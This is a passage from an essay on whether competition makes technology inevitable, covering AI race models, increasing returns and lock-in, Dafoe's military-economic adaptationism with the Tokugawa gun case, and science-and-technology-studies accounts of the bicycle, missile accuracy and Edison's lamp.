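The model's most surprising result is that more information can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if every team knows every capability. A team has a reason to take fewer safety precautions if it learns that it is weak or, when it is leading, that a rival is close.

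This result depends on the model's assumptions. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also found that information affects risk, but in their model states that know each other's capabilities are safer than states that know only their own, except in very decisive races. States that discover a large gap between them compete less. A race is decisive when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory, and such races were usually more dangerous in their model. Raising s in the two-developer market has much the same effect.

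*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states over time. It was written with choices like President Eisenhower's in mind, who gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew this made an unintended nuclear war more likely. In the model, each state can wait or deploy some version of a new technology. Deploying a version at the limit of its knowledge gives a state a better chance of winning, but also makes a disaster that harms both states more likely. A state that waits may learn how to deploy the technology more safely, but its rival may win in the meantime. In this model a disaster is always worse than losing, even for the bitterest rivals.

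Whether a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one depends on how adversarial the rivals are and how capable the trailing state is. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state that is fairly capable will gamble on unsafe technology if the rivals are highly adversarial, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the trailing state is weak, it won't gamble until it has caught up, so catching up raises the risk.

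Safer technology can also make the race more dangerous. Consider a numerical example in which two states have low enmity and one starts ahead. If deploying the most powerful version available carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster, both states always deploy it. Above about 20%, both can hold back as long as one of them is ahead. Reducing the danger from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the overall chance of disaster, because the states would start taking a risk they used to avoid. Once the states are already deploying their most powerful versions, further safety improvements reduce the overall risk.

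For some payoffs, Stafford and colleagues found several equilibria, some safer than others. The gap in safety between them was largest when the temptation to trade safety for performance was moderate. In those cases, each state would hold back only if it expected the other to do the same. The technology and the payoffs then don't determine the outcome, which depends on what the rivals believe about each other. Stafford and colleagues reported the safest equilibrium in each case, so their results describe races in which the states coordinate as well as they can.

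Rivals can also change the payoffs by making a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They show that such a pact can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it.

### Momentum and increasing returns

Payoffs also change over time because of what people have already done. Thomas Hughes set out his idea of technological momentum in a study of electric power systems. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that he thought the course of a large system depends on social pressures and constraints as well as on what the science and materials allow, and did not think technology drives itself. But *Momentum*, which discusses electricity and the airlines, observes that once people have made the basic decisions about such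 a system, it tends to keep its direction. Companies have built plants, engineers have made careers in the existing methods, and customers have bought equipment that fits them.

To add momentum to the two-developer market, suppose that both developers have been fast for ten years. Their staff, contracts and software all depend on quick releases, and changing to careful methods would now cost each of them 2. The penalty of 4 would have worked at the start, but it is no longer enough. Against a careful rival, a developer earns 4 by staying fast and paying the penalty, but only 3 by changing. Against a fast rival, it loses 1 by staying fast and 2 by changing. A penalty of 6 would still work, so control remains possible, but the delay has raised the penalty it requires, as a soft determinist would expect of a mature system.

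Sunk costs are one source of inertia. Another is increasing returns, where a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), models users who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose each user values their favourite at 10 and the alternative at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. Once A is five users ahead, even people who prefer B do better by choosing A. Everyone after that chooses A, so its lead keeps growing and the market is "locked in".

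Under increasing returns, two competing technologies, A and B, may start with equal chances, but if the first three users happen to prefer A, its chance of taking the market rises to 80%. Early luck averages out under diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so an early lead does not reinforce itself. Arthur contrasts two views of history. Friedrich Engels thought that without Napoleon somebody else would have filled his place, and markets with diminishing returns behave rather like that. The other view is that small accidents can decide the result, as they can in markets with increasing returns.

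Arthur thought this might explain why petrol cars displaced steam cars. Petrol cars gained their decisive advantage in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars. Larger manufacturers then switched to petrol cars and produced them in quantity. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have done as well or better with equal development. This is hard to test, because no industry spent the following decades improving steam cars as much.

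Lock-in is hard to reverse by small steps. A modest subsidy for the losing technology achieves nothing if the gap is already wider than the subsidy, while a very large one may push the whole market the other way. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, added that expectations can make lock-in worse, since people who expect a technology to win have a reason to adopt it now. Such a market fits neither half of hard determinism, because nothing about A made its victory necessary, and although no single user can undo it afterwards, the users could still all move to B together.

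The model leaves out several things that might prevent lock-in, such as users waiting before they choose and owners setting the technologies' prices. Arthur notes that the two technologies may also share the market if the benefits of further adoption eventually level off.

Increasing returns could also explain why s might be as high as 0.9. The economist's own page, *W. Brian Arthur*, describes how a technology that gets ahead gains a larger network of users, which increases its advantage and can lock in much of the market. A developer in such a market would have good reason to release early. But if customers can switch to a rival's AI system quickly and without loss, an early release keeps them only briefly, and s may be much closer to 0.55. The strength of the incentive to hurry therefore depends on switching costs and learning from use, which researchers can measure.

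### How structure explains what individuals do

In all these models, people or organisations make the decisions. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a way for structural explanations to be informative without treating structures as extra agents. On their account, the market could help explain an accident even if a particular executive caused it by choosing to release a system early.

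*Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (2023) describes a "program model" that allows social structures some real influence on events and on individual behaviour. In this model, a structural condition makes it likely that some more specific cause will be present to produce an event, rather than producing the event directly. For example, when a sealed glass flask of boiling water cracks, one group of molecules has struck the glass hard enough to crack it. But the water's temperature explains why the flask cracked, because at that temperature some group of molecules was almost bound to crack it, even if this one had not.

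In the two-developer market, the high value of s corresponds to the temperature. One executive may hurry because she wants a bonus, another because he fears bankruptcy, and a third because he thinks the product is ready. A detailed explanation identifies the actual executive and motive, while a structural explanation adds that most other people in the same position would also have hurried. *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit, 1992) challenges the assumption, which it attributes to the social theorist Jon Elster, that a more detailed explanation is always better. A prosecutor investigating an accident needs to know who approved the release, but a legislator who wants to prevent the next accident needs to know whether a different executive would have approved it too.

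How much the structure explains depends on how often people in that position would do the same thing. With the logistic rule at s = 0.9, a randomly chosen replacement for the executive would hurry about 95% of the time. At s = 0.62, the replacement would hurry only 55% of the time, so the executive's character explains much more of what happened. *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 2* (2003) lists "resilience explanation", Jackson and Pettit's term for this kind of stability, among the ideas in their defence of structural accounts, along with a distinction between a cause that produces an effect and a condition that is only causally relevant to it.

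*A modest proposal for interpreting structural explanations* (1998) argues that the program model offers nothing importantly new on the metaphysical problem of how the social sciences can exist legitimately alongside physics. If physical events, or individual decisions, already fully cause an outcome, saying that structures "program" for it may only rename the problem. This objection matters much less for policy than for metaphysics, because lowering s or adding a penalty changes how often developers hurry, and a legislator can rely on that change without settling whether s is itself a cause in the fullest sense.

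The two-developer example makes one large assumption about people, that they care about revenue. A developer with no interest in market share would ignore a rise in s. *Social structural explanation* separates structural explanations that depend on psychology in this way from those that don't. Selection could provide an explanation of the second kind. If careful companies go bankrupt and fast ones survive, fast companies will come to fill the market even if no executive ever responds to an incentive. Dafoe makes a similar argument about whole societies.

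## When does competition make a technology hard to refuse?

In 2015 Dafoe extended the argument about bankrupt companies to societies, which can lose wars, land and trade. He called the theory military-economic adaptationism. It answers the objection to technological determinism that machines do not force people to act.

Lynn White, the historian who traced feudalism to the stirrup, himself raised the objection that a new device opens a door but compels nobody to enter. Dafoe agrees that it opens a door, but in a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours he replied that military and economic competition "forces us through". Everyone can ignore a new technology as long as nobody gains much from it. Once one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others come under pressure to adopt it too, and a group that holds out may lose its resources to the adopters.

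### What the theory claims

Dafoe's theory covers situations that meet three conditions:

1. Military or economic competition is intense and goes on for a long time.
2. Technology makes new social arrangements possible, such as factory work, mass armies or a national electricity grid.
3. Some of those arrangements give a society a military or economic advantage.

When all three hold, the advantageous arrangements should spread and the alternatives should become rare, even if most people would have preferred them. Agriculture may be an example. Dafoe noted in the interview that the health and welfare of the median person probably declined for a long time after people took up farming. But farming feeds far more people per square mile than hunting does, so farmers could outnumber and displace better-fed foragers. "Adaptation" here means fitness for competition and does not imply that anybody's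 life improves.

A society's freedom to refuse a useful technology therefore depends on its rivals. It can do without the technology until a stronger rival decides to interfere. If competition is weak, or the technology gives nobody an advantage, the theory doesn't predict whether a society will adopt it, and taste, politics and habit can decide.

Dafoe therefore treats military-economic adaptationism as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which people and circumstances select among technologies and ways of living for many reasons, as when a cyclist buys a bicycle for its looks. In the interview he described several levels of selection. An artist can make whatever she likes in her studio, but if she wants her kind of art to be everywhere, she will need money, and powerful groups must not oppose it too strongly. Economic and military competition are above culture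 and psychology, and in his doctoral thesis Dafoe put the natural environment above those, since a civilisation can win all its wars and still fail because its way of living is unsustainable.

### Adapting before defeat

Competition changes a society most crudely through defeat. The winner replaces the loser's institutions, or the loser becomes too poor to maintain them, even if nobody on the losing side has learned anything. Imitation is usually quicker. A government sees a neighbour's army win and copies its training, perhaps without knowing which part mattered.

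People also adapt before anyone has beaten them. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection, a term he took from a historian of aircraft design. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel and discard the bad ones, rather than building each plane and seeing whether it crashes. Governments can use war games in the same way, and companies can use market research.

Vicarious selection helps the theory explain much ordinary behaviour. A historian who follows a ministry or a workshop from day to day will rarely see a war, but the people there may have been preparing for one all along. Their preparations also fit other explanations, however. If a minister buys a weapon because she expects a rival to buy it, a historian could just as reasonably say that an ideology of national greatness moved her. Dafoe conceded in the interview that this is a "methodological challenge".

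Researchers can sometimes tell whether ministers are buying a weapon because of competition or ideology. Ministers are probably responding to competition if they stop buying the weapon when the threat recedes or when exercises show that it does not work, just as an engineer changes a wing that fails in the wind tunnel. If they keep buying it regardless, ideology is the better explanation. A researcher needs this kind of evidence before counting an anticipated defeat as a case of selection.

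### Electricity in wartime Britain

Dafoe took one of his two main cases from Thomas Hughes, the historian who wrote about technological momentum. Early in the twentieth century, Britain had many small, local electricity systems. Hughes thought they suited British ideas of democracy because they were under local rather than national control. They were also expensive, because large turbines burn less coal per unit of electricity and linked power stations can share spare capacity instead of each keeping its own.

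During the First World War, factories making munitions needed a great deal of power, and Britain could no longer afford the small systems so easily. The government encouraged larger, connected ones, against the political values that had kept the old ones going. Dafoe's point is that a community can keep an inefficient arrangement that it likes until a crisis makes it too costly. (In the interview he dated the change to the Second World War, but this must be a slip, because the national grid was already running by then.)

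The case supports a soft shaping claim. War made small local electricity systems harder to keep, and Britain moved away from them. But Parliament did not set up the body that built the national grid until 1926, eight years after the war ended, so cheaper electricity may have been a sufficient reason without any military threat. Competition also left Parliament a choice about who would own and control the new system. Parliament gave a central board control of the grid and let towns and private companies go on owning power stations.

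British officials foresaw the harm an inefficient electricity system would do and acted before it happened. Small power stations did not lead to Britain's conquest either, so this is a case of vicarious selection. As usual in such cases, it is difficult to separate real pressure from people's ideas about it. Comparing Britain with countries that stayed out of the war would help show how much the fighting contributed.

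### Did Japan give up the gun?

Dafoe's other case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers from the early seventeenth century until the 1860s. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, had made the case famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). In his account, as Kirkus Reviews (1979) summarised it, the Japanese took up guns in the sixteenth century and improved them, adding, for instance, a waterproof cover for firing in the rain. By 1575 guns had proved more effective than swords, but after 1637 the Japanese turned away from them for more than two hundred years.

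Perrin thought this proved that people can control technology. In a passage the Nippon Foundation quotes, he recommended Japan's experience as a model for controlling nuclear weapons. The reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine (*a giant step back*, 1979) was "not at all sure", because these events took place in a closed, feudal country during a long peace.

Dafoe used the same history to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. As he told it in the interview, the shogunate gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had "lost the technology". In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived to open the country to trade, with steamships that could move upwind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to use if they wanted him to stop, and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government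 under the emperor set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Dafoe considers the case unusually clean because a community chose to do without a powerful technology and could keep to that choice only as long as stronger countries allowed it.

However, historians of Japan reject the first half of this story. Enomoto (2018) reports in *Giving Up the Gun?* that they have criticised Perrin since the 1980s for ignoring the archives, which record many guns. In the Kumamoto domain, the lord's survey counted 1,630 guns among peasants in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In 1745 the 955 households of the villages on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns for hunting, and by 1836 they had 586. Peasants in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the warriors there had only 200.

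Enomoto also explains how the misunderstanding may have arisen. An ordinance of 1588 did order peasants to hand over every kind of weapon, including guns. But its next article mentioned only swords, and officials mostly used the ordinance to visibly distinguish warriors from everyone else. Even that practice varied from place to place, and the lord of Kumamoto, for example, fined peasants who failed to carry a short sword.

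Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, found that villagers thought of guns as farm tools for scaring or killing animals that damaged crops, and did not use them in conflicts with each other. In the 1840s, before Perry arrived, domestic anxiety about masterless samurai and other disorderly groups led people to see guns as weapons again.

Gunsmiths had not forgotten their trade either. Output fell a long way, and the smiths at Nagahama, the official centre of production, received a stipend whether they made guns or not, but they were still making guns there in the early eighteenth century. It is therefore more accurate to say that Japan's rulers restricted gunmaking and stopped trying to improve guns for war. The claim that Japan "gave up most firearms" is too strong, and the claim that it "lost the technology" is wrong.

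They could do this because there was hardly any war. The shogunate had defeated its rivals, and it made the regional lords spend much of their time and money in the capital, where their wives and heirs lived as hostages. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes the explanation that the lords could not obtain guns, so the government did not need to produce them either. He thinks the warriors' disdain for guns is still important context, since many hated the idea of poor people killing their social betters, but it need not have been the practical cause.

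This corrected history fits Dafoe's theory quite well. His first condition is intense and lasting competition. When the shogunate suppressed competition inside Japan, and the sea kept foreign armies away, the pressure to improve weapons almost disappeared. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested that Japan could never have fallen so far behind if it had been on the steppes of Asia. Without wars to fight, Japan lost little by neglecting its guns, so the case is weak evidence for what Perrin needed it to show, that a country can refuse a technology while it is under pressure to adopt it.

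The events after 1853 are better evidence. The number of guns in mountain villages did not affect what Perry's steamships and cannon could do, and fear of foreign power was plainly one reason Japan industrialised. It did so without being conquered first. The Japanese had seen what Europeans were doing in China, and groups fought over how to respond. They anticipated defeat and adapted by imitating the countries that threatened them.

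The case also shows why it matters how long "eventually" is. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that a rival has a 1% chance each year of forcing a society to accept a technology it has refused. The refusal then has about a 90% chance of lasting ten years (0.99¹⁰), but only an 11% chance of lasting 216 years, the time from 1637 to 1853. Over several centuries the technology looks almost irresistible, yet people living in any one decade could reasonably expect to do without it. *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly claims that decision-makers who resist replacing humans with AI will eventually be displaced by those who do not. Judging whether that should worry anyone now requires some idea of the yearly chance, which Dafoe's theory does not provide.

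### Where competition is weaker

Dafoe thinks competition is most binding where nature fixes its rules and less binding where law does. Physics determines whether a shell goes through a ship's armour, and no court can change the result. In a market, governments write many of the rules. They can change which companies survive by taxing the cotton-picking machine or making a hasty AI developer pay for its accidents. They are less willing to do this when their country is competing with others that have laxer laws. Economic competition between countries is therefore less binding than war but more binding than competition in a regulated domestic market.

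In 2015 Dafoe thought that military pressure had become weaker than it was for most of history. Wiblin pressed him on this in the interview, arguing that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of a French invasion can hardly be shaping its housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition had "declined a lot" and that countries now share much more of a global culture, which may change what kinds of society succeed. But he added that a warning about falling behind an adversary can still push a country into reforms at home. That seems true of weapons and perhaps of AI, but it is much less plausible for the many technologies with no obvious bearing on national power.

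His other warning was that a theory of selection makes it too easy to invent an explanation for any institution that exists, like Kipling's *Just So Stories* about how the leopard got its spots. A theorist can say that the shoguns' restrictions on guns were adaptive because they kept order, and that their successors' purchases of guns were adaptive because they kept foreigners out. The risk is smaller if the researcher says in advance what the advantage is and measures it separately from adoption. An engineer could, for example, compare the cost of a unit of electricity from small and large systems. The theory would then predict that the societies most exposed to competition will adopt the cheaper system first, and this prediction could fail. Two cases chosen because they illustrate the theory cannot test it in this way, although researchers have since tested some claims about military technology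 statistically.

### Does the theory need a mechanism?

Philosophers had already argued about explanations of this type. In 1978 G. A. Cohen defended Marx's theory of history as a set of functional explanations, which explain a thing by its effects. For example, birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Cohen argued that societies likewise have the economic relations they do because those relations help their productive powers develop.

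An effect comes after its cause, so it is not obvious how it could explain the cause. Cohen's answer was that the explanation lies in a fact that was already true beforehand, about what the thing would do. Write E for an arrangement, such as a national grid, and F for its benefit, such as cheap power. His explanations then rest on a law of the form

if (E would bring about F), then E comes about.

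The benefit does not reach back in time. It was already true that a grid would produce cheap power before anyone built it.

Jon Elster, whose preference for detailed explanations Jackson and Pettit criticised, thought such a law was not enough without an account of how the benefit brings the arrangement about or keeps it going. Without that mechanism, the benefit and the arrangement might occur together by coincidence, or a third factor might explain both. Wealth, for example, might put a country in a good position to benefit from a grid and also let it afford one, along with many things that bring it no benefit. Cohen replied that people can have good reason to accept a functional explanation before they know how it works. Naturalists before Darwin saw that the parts of animals suited their ways of life and rightly thought this was no accident, though none of them could say how it happened.

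Dafoe's view in 2025 had something of both. He compared historians to scientists studying water. Some know that wind makes ripples, and others know that thrown rocks make waves. Then an eccentric colleague reports that all over the world the water is highest when the Moon is overhead, but she can't explain why. Dafoe said the others would be wrong to dismiss her, but that somebody still has to find the mechanism. For the long trends of history, such as faster transport and taller buildings, he proposed military and economic competition as the mechanism.

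This meets Elster's demand in form. Conquest removes societies that lack an arrangement, imitation spreads it, and foresight leads people to choose it deliberately, though deliberate choice is ordinary intention and hardly needs a functional explanation. But Elster would also want to know which of these operated in a given case, which matters because the remedies differ. A country that faces conquest is in danger whatever it believes about its neighbours. If it is arming only because it expects them to arm, inspections or a treaty might remove the reason. Cohen's defence makes it reasonable to look for a competitive explanation of a long trend, but it does not help much with choosing a policy.

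### Did Dafoe's position harden?

By 2025 Dafoe was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer. Some of what he told 80,000 Hours sounds more determinist than a theory with three conditions. He thought that people often overstate path dependence, the idea that early choices decide which technology wins. He said that even if people had invested heavily in a different path early on, the path they actually took was often still the likely one because of its costs and benefits. He differs here from Arthur, who suspected that steam cars might have done as well as petrol cars.

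He also saw a "seeming inevitability" in the timing of AI breakthroughs. Researchers had the basic ideas for training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. If those ideas had not already existed, somebody would probably have found them soon after computing became cheap, because any doctoral student could then experiment. He also expected general-purpose AI systems to win out over narrow ones, though he called this something to keep checking.

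Dafoe acknowledged critics' complaint that talk of inevitable AI deprives citizens of agency. He answered that people who want to shape history need a realistic model of what is possible, or they will put their effort where the system fully counteracts it. He applied this to his own field, where researchers worried about safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method also made AI much more useful as a product, and Dafoe guessed that without those researchers, the market might have demanded something similar perhaps two years later.

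But he still called safety research a very good bet, and wanted more of it to go to problems the market would not solve in time, such as AI systems that hide their aims. He compared this work to the seat belt, which somebody could have invented before the car. He said AGI could take many forms, and that it matters which kind people build and in what order its abilities arrive. He also thought a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals at pivotal moments, and gave this as a reason for leaving an independent research centre to advise DeepMind's leaders from inside.

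So he took a firmer tone on some points but did not adopt hard determinism. He kept the theory he published in 2015 and repeated its main limit, the decline of military competition. An employee of an AI company has an interest in believing that anyone who stopped would soon lose ground to somebody else, which is a reason to check the argument carefully. But he published the theory years before he joined the company.

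### Few rivals and little time

There is some tension between the importance Dafoe gives to competition and the importance he gives to a few individuals. This tension is easier to understand when there are few competitors, because competition selects the more effective arrangement more reliably over many trials. Suppose the more effective of two arrangements wins any single contest 60% of the time. The worse one then has a 40% chance of winning a single contest, but only about a 2% chance of winning most of 101 independent contests. Competition among thousands of farming villages over several thousand years is more like the case with many contests, while a race between two countries or four companies is closer to a single contest, which luck or one leader's judgement could easily decide.

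Selection also takes time. Suppose that 1% of an economy uses a new arrangement, and that this part grows two percentage points a year faster than the rest. It would take about 230 years to reach half of the economy. With an advantage of fifty points a year, it would take about eleven. AI might give companies an advantage closer to fifty points, and bankruptcies and new entrants could then change a market quickly. Armies and political systems change more slowly, because it usually takes a war or a long decline to show that one has failed. If several generations of AI appear between two wars, war will not have selected among the ways of using any of them.

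States would have to rely on anticipation instead, which is only as reliable as the model behind it. A wind tunnel can test an aircraft design because air behaves in the tunnel as it does in the sky. Nobody has a comparable test for a war between countries with AI systems more capable than any now in use, and experience of earlier wars may mislead states. They can make mistakes even about familiar weapons. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the United States was ahead, but by then this belief, which no war had tested, had helped to speed up the American missile programme.

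Competition between a few powerful rivals can still put heavy pressure on each of them, as in the two-developer market. But it lacks the long record of trial and error that would justify confidence about where the pressure leads. Selection also cannot correct the worst mistakes, because it depends on careful competitors surviving to replace reckless ones, as when companies take over a bankrupt rival's customers. No society would survive to do this if a reckless use of AI killed everyone.

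## What have historians and sociologists shown against determinism?

Dafoe's theory is about trends that last for generations, while most of the evidence against determinism comes from scholars who studied smaller cases: the engineers who designed particular machines and the people who bought, altered or attacked them. These scholars work in science and technology studies (STS), a largely historical and sociological field that examines how people make and use science and technology. Many are social constructivists, who explain a technology's form and success by the groups that interpret, design and use it. They mainly dispute the autonomy claim, that technology develops along a path people do little to choose.

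### How the bicycle got its shape

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, argued that historians see a straight line of improvement in the bicycle's development only by looking backwards. In the familiar history, the high-wheeled "Ordinary", later nicknamed the penny-farthing, was fast but dangerous, so engineers made the wheels smaller, drove the back wheel with a chain and arrived at the "safety bicycle", which resembles a modern bicycle. But many designs competed in the 1880s. The familiar history treats safer versions of the Ordinary, such as the Xtraordinary of 1878 and the Facile of 1879, as amusing mistakes, although manufacturers sold some of them commercially. It also gives an important place to Lawson's Bicyclette, an early bicycle with a rear chain drive, although it was a commercial failure.

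Pinch and Bijker took their approach from the sociology of science, where some researchers try to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. If a sociologist explains belief in N-rays, which do not exist, by physicists' training and loyalties, she should look for similar causes of belief in X-rays, which do exist. For machines, this means a historian can't explain a design's success just by saying that it worked. In *The Social Construction of Technology*, a critical review of the approach, Klein and Kleinman (2002) explain that, on this view, designing stops when the groups involved accept that the machine works for them.

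Pinch and Bijker began by identifying the "relevant social groups", whose members attach the same meaning to an object. The Ordinary's riders were "young men of means and nerve", who used it mainly for sport. Women were not supposed to ride it, though they could ride tricycles. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if she had no other way to reach church. Another group, the anti-cyclists, threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels.

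The next step was to list each group's problems with the machine and the possible solutions. Some riders wanted speed and others wanted safety, and a design that gave more of one might give less of the other. Women also had to work out what to wear on a high wheel. Some solutions were social rather than technical. A lower frame would help a woman in a skirt, but so would a change in attitudes towards women in trousers.

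Pinch and Bijker then looked for "interpretative flexibility", meaning that groups see different things in the same object and that engineers can design it in more than one way. Their best example is the air tyre. Some people saw it as a solution to the vibration of small-wheeled bicycles. Others saw it as a way to go faster, and some engineers saw it as an ugly device that would make bicycles slip sideways even more. One reviewer at a cycle exhibition thought its appearance alone would keep it out of general use.

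The last step is "closure", when the groups stop arguing about the design. Sometimes somebody declares a problem solved, for instance by advertising a bicycle as safe. The argument over the air tyre ended differently, because people changed their minds about which problem it solved. UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes on the study, explains that sport cyclists had not been concerned about vibration, but the tyre's extra speed won them over. Agreement on the whole machine took nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898. By the end, people took for granted that a "safety bicycle" had low wheels, a rear chain, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

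The study is good evidence against the idea that each bicycle led naturally to the next, because people took rival designs seriously and some of them sold. It is weaker evidence that cyclists could have ended up with a very different machine. Racers chose to value speed, but which tyre was faster was not up to them, and it would have been hard to keep them on solid tyres once they were losing races. There is stronger evidence from 1934, when cycling's international governing body barred recumbent bicycles, whose riders lie back, after a cyclist had used one to break the record for distance covered in an hour. The upright bicycle owes some of its later dominance to that rule.

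All of this concerns the autonomy claim. Pinch and Bijker explain how people shaped the bicycle, but say little about how it changed society. A reader could accept their whole account and still believe that cheap bicycles changed where people worked and whom they married.

### Why missiles became more accurate

Missile guidance is a harder case for constructivists because accuracy improved so steadily. American land-based missiles of around 1960 would typically have missed their targets by a few kilometres, and by the late 1980s the newest would have missed by about a hundred metres. The American Physical Society's *Reviews* (1994) describes as widely accepted the view that technological imperatives had driven much of the arms race. Some economists call steady improvement like this a "natural trajectory". MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) argues that increasing accuracy was neither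 natural nor inevitable.

MacKenzie followed the history of inertial guidance, in which gyroscopes and accelerometers inside a missile track its motion without any signal from outside. How much accuracy a military service wanted depended on what it planned to destroy. A nuclear weapon that misses the centre of a city by a kilometre still destroys the city, but a missile in a buried concrete silo may survive the same miss. By a common rule of thumb, the threat to such a silo is proportional to

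Y^(2/3) / d²,

where Y is the weapon's explosive yield and d is its typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance therefore does as much as multiplying the yield by eight. The US Navy first built its Polaris missile mainly to threaten cities, so it could put other goals ahead of accuracy. Parts of the Air Force wanted to hit Soviet weapons, and they had good reason to pay for better gyroscopes.

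MacKenzie's best evidence is a comparison with aircraft. Airlines bought inertial navigation systems too, but they could accept an error that grew by about one nautical mile per hour, because the crew could see the runway or pick up a radio beacon at the end of the flight. Manufacturers therefore concentrated on making the systems cheaper and more reliable. The same kind of instrument developed in different directions for different customers. This is close to the test of hard determinism set out earlier, in which the technology stays the same and people's choices vary.

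On MacKenzie's account, a natural trajectory is an institution. Laboratories, officers and suppliers expected missile accuracy to keep improving, so they trained people, asked for money and set targets on that assumption, which helped bring the improvement about. If enough of them had stopped believing in it or lost their funding, the improvement would have slowed or stopped.

MacKenzie didn't think that presidents or the Cold War had simply dictated the missiles either. In a passage that Beauman (2020) quotes on his blog, he compares nuclear politics to office politics, which outsiders find intricate and boring. He says they prefer the "memorable but misleading simplicities of technological and macropolitical determinism".

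MacKenzie's book makes a hard autonomy claim about missile accuracy very difficult to defend. A soft claim is still defensible, because an institution that expects improvement and pays for it makes further improvement likely, much as Hughes's momentum does. Dafoe could add that military rivalry helps explain why Congress kept paying. MacKenzie shows that this rivalry worked through many organisations that might have acted differently, but he does not show that most other arrangements would have left missiles inaccurate. The Soviet Union also improved its missiles, often with different designs.

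The case also bears on the shaping claim that accurate missiles pushed American strategy towards attacking Soviet forces. Accuracy did make such attacks more practical, but some planners had already wanted to make them, which was partly why engineers pursued accuracy. A historian who started with the finished missile would miss this influence of strategy on its design.

### Do technologies still have effects?

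MacKenzie and Wajcman, who split determinism into its two halves, collected many such studies under the name "social shaping". They argue that economic and political considerations enter into the technical details of a design. Their examples include Thomas Edison's light bulb. Edison wanted to sell electric light at a price that could compete with gas, and the copper for the wires was expensive. For a single lamp, the ratio of power wasted in the wires to power used in the filament is

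r / R,

where r is the resistance of the wires and R that of the filament. If R is ten times higher, r can be ten times higher with the same proportion of waste, and the wires need only a tenth as much copper. Edison therefore looked for a high-resistance filament. The laws of electricity told him how to save copper, but the price of gas and copper gave him a reason to.

MacKenzie and Wajcman agree with determinists that technology shapes society, including how people live together. They object to treating it as an outside force with simple effects. In *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, Hess (2015) finds the same two faults in some scholarly accounts, which explain historical change by a single cause and ignore society's influence on technology. Hess quotes Langdon Winner's 1977 warning to "avoid throwing out the baby with the methodological bath water". Researchers can correct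 both faults and still study technology's effects.

A study of early cars in the American countryside shows how hard it is to leave such effects out of an explanation. Ronald Kline and Trevor Pinch (1996), whose work Klein and Kleinman discuss, found that rural men adapted cars for use as mobile power sources. Women drove the cars but had little part in redesigning them, because people regarded men as the technical experts. The car's effects therefore depended partly on ideas about men and women that predated it. This counts against a hard shaping claim, on which the same machine would have the same effects everywhere.

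But Kline and Pinch also had to explain why a movement against cars failed. They said that the advantages of cars became clear as manufacturers made more that could cope with rural roads, and as these cars ended rural isolation. This is a soft shaping claim by a founder of the constructivist approach. Klein and Kleinman thought the explanation was too simple, and asked how well organised and funded the movement was, and how much advertising and cheaper cars had affected sales. Those are fair questions, but even a well-funded campaign would have found it hard to persuade isolated farmers to give up cars that took them to town.

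### Who gets a say in the design?

Winner made a broader complaint in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). A black box is a device that people use without asking what goes on inside it. Constructivists had opened the box by studying the people who designed such devices, but Winner thought they showed too little interest in how the devices then affected everyone else. He also asked who decides which social groups are relevant, since a study of the groups that argued over a design may leave out people who were affected by it but never had a chance to argue. He criticised constructivists for neglecting the deeper economic and cultural patterns behind design disputes, and for declining to say whether an outcome was good or bad.

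Klein and Kleinman developed the point about missing groups. Bijker recommended finding the relevant groups by "rolling a snowball", which means asking a few participants who else matters, then asking those people, and so on. This method is likely to miss people whom the participants had excluded or had never heard of. The results can also vary with the researcher. Pinch and Bijker's bicycle study dealt mainly with two groups of potential riders, while Bijker's later version gave manufacturers a larger role and also covered Parliament and advertising.

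Bijker described how lamp manufacturers and electricity companies in the United States settled on a high-intensity fluorescent lamp rather than a proposed high-efficiency lamp that would have let customers buy less electricity. He mentioned in passing that nobody informed the public, a point Klein and Kleinman thought deserved to be central. A few large companies can organise much more easily than millions of households, and these companies also controlled who took part in the design. The manufacturers were also constrained, because they knew they could not promote new lighting without the electricity companies' help.

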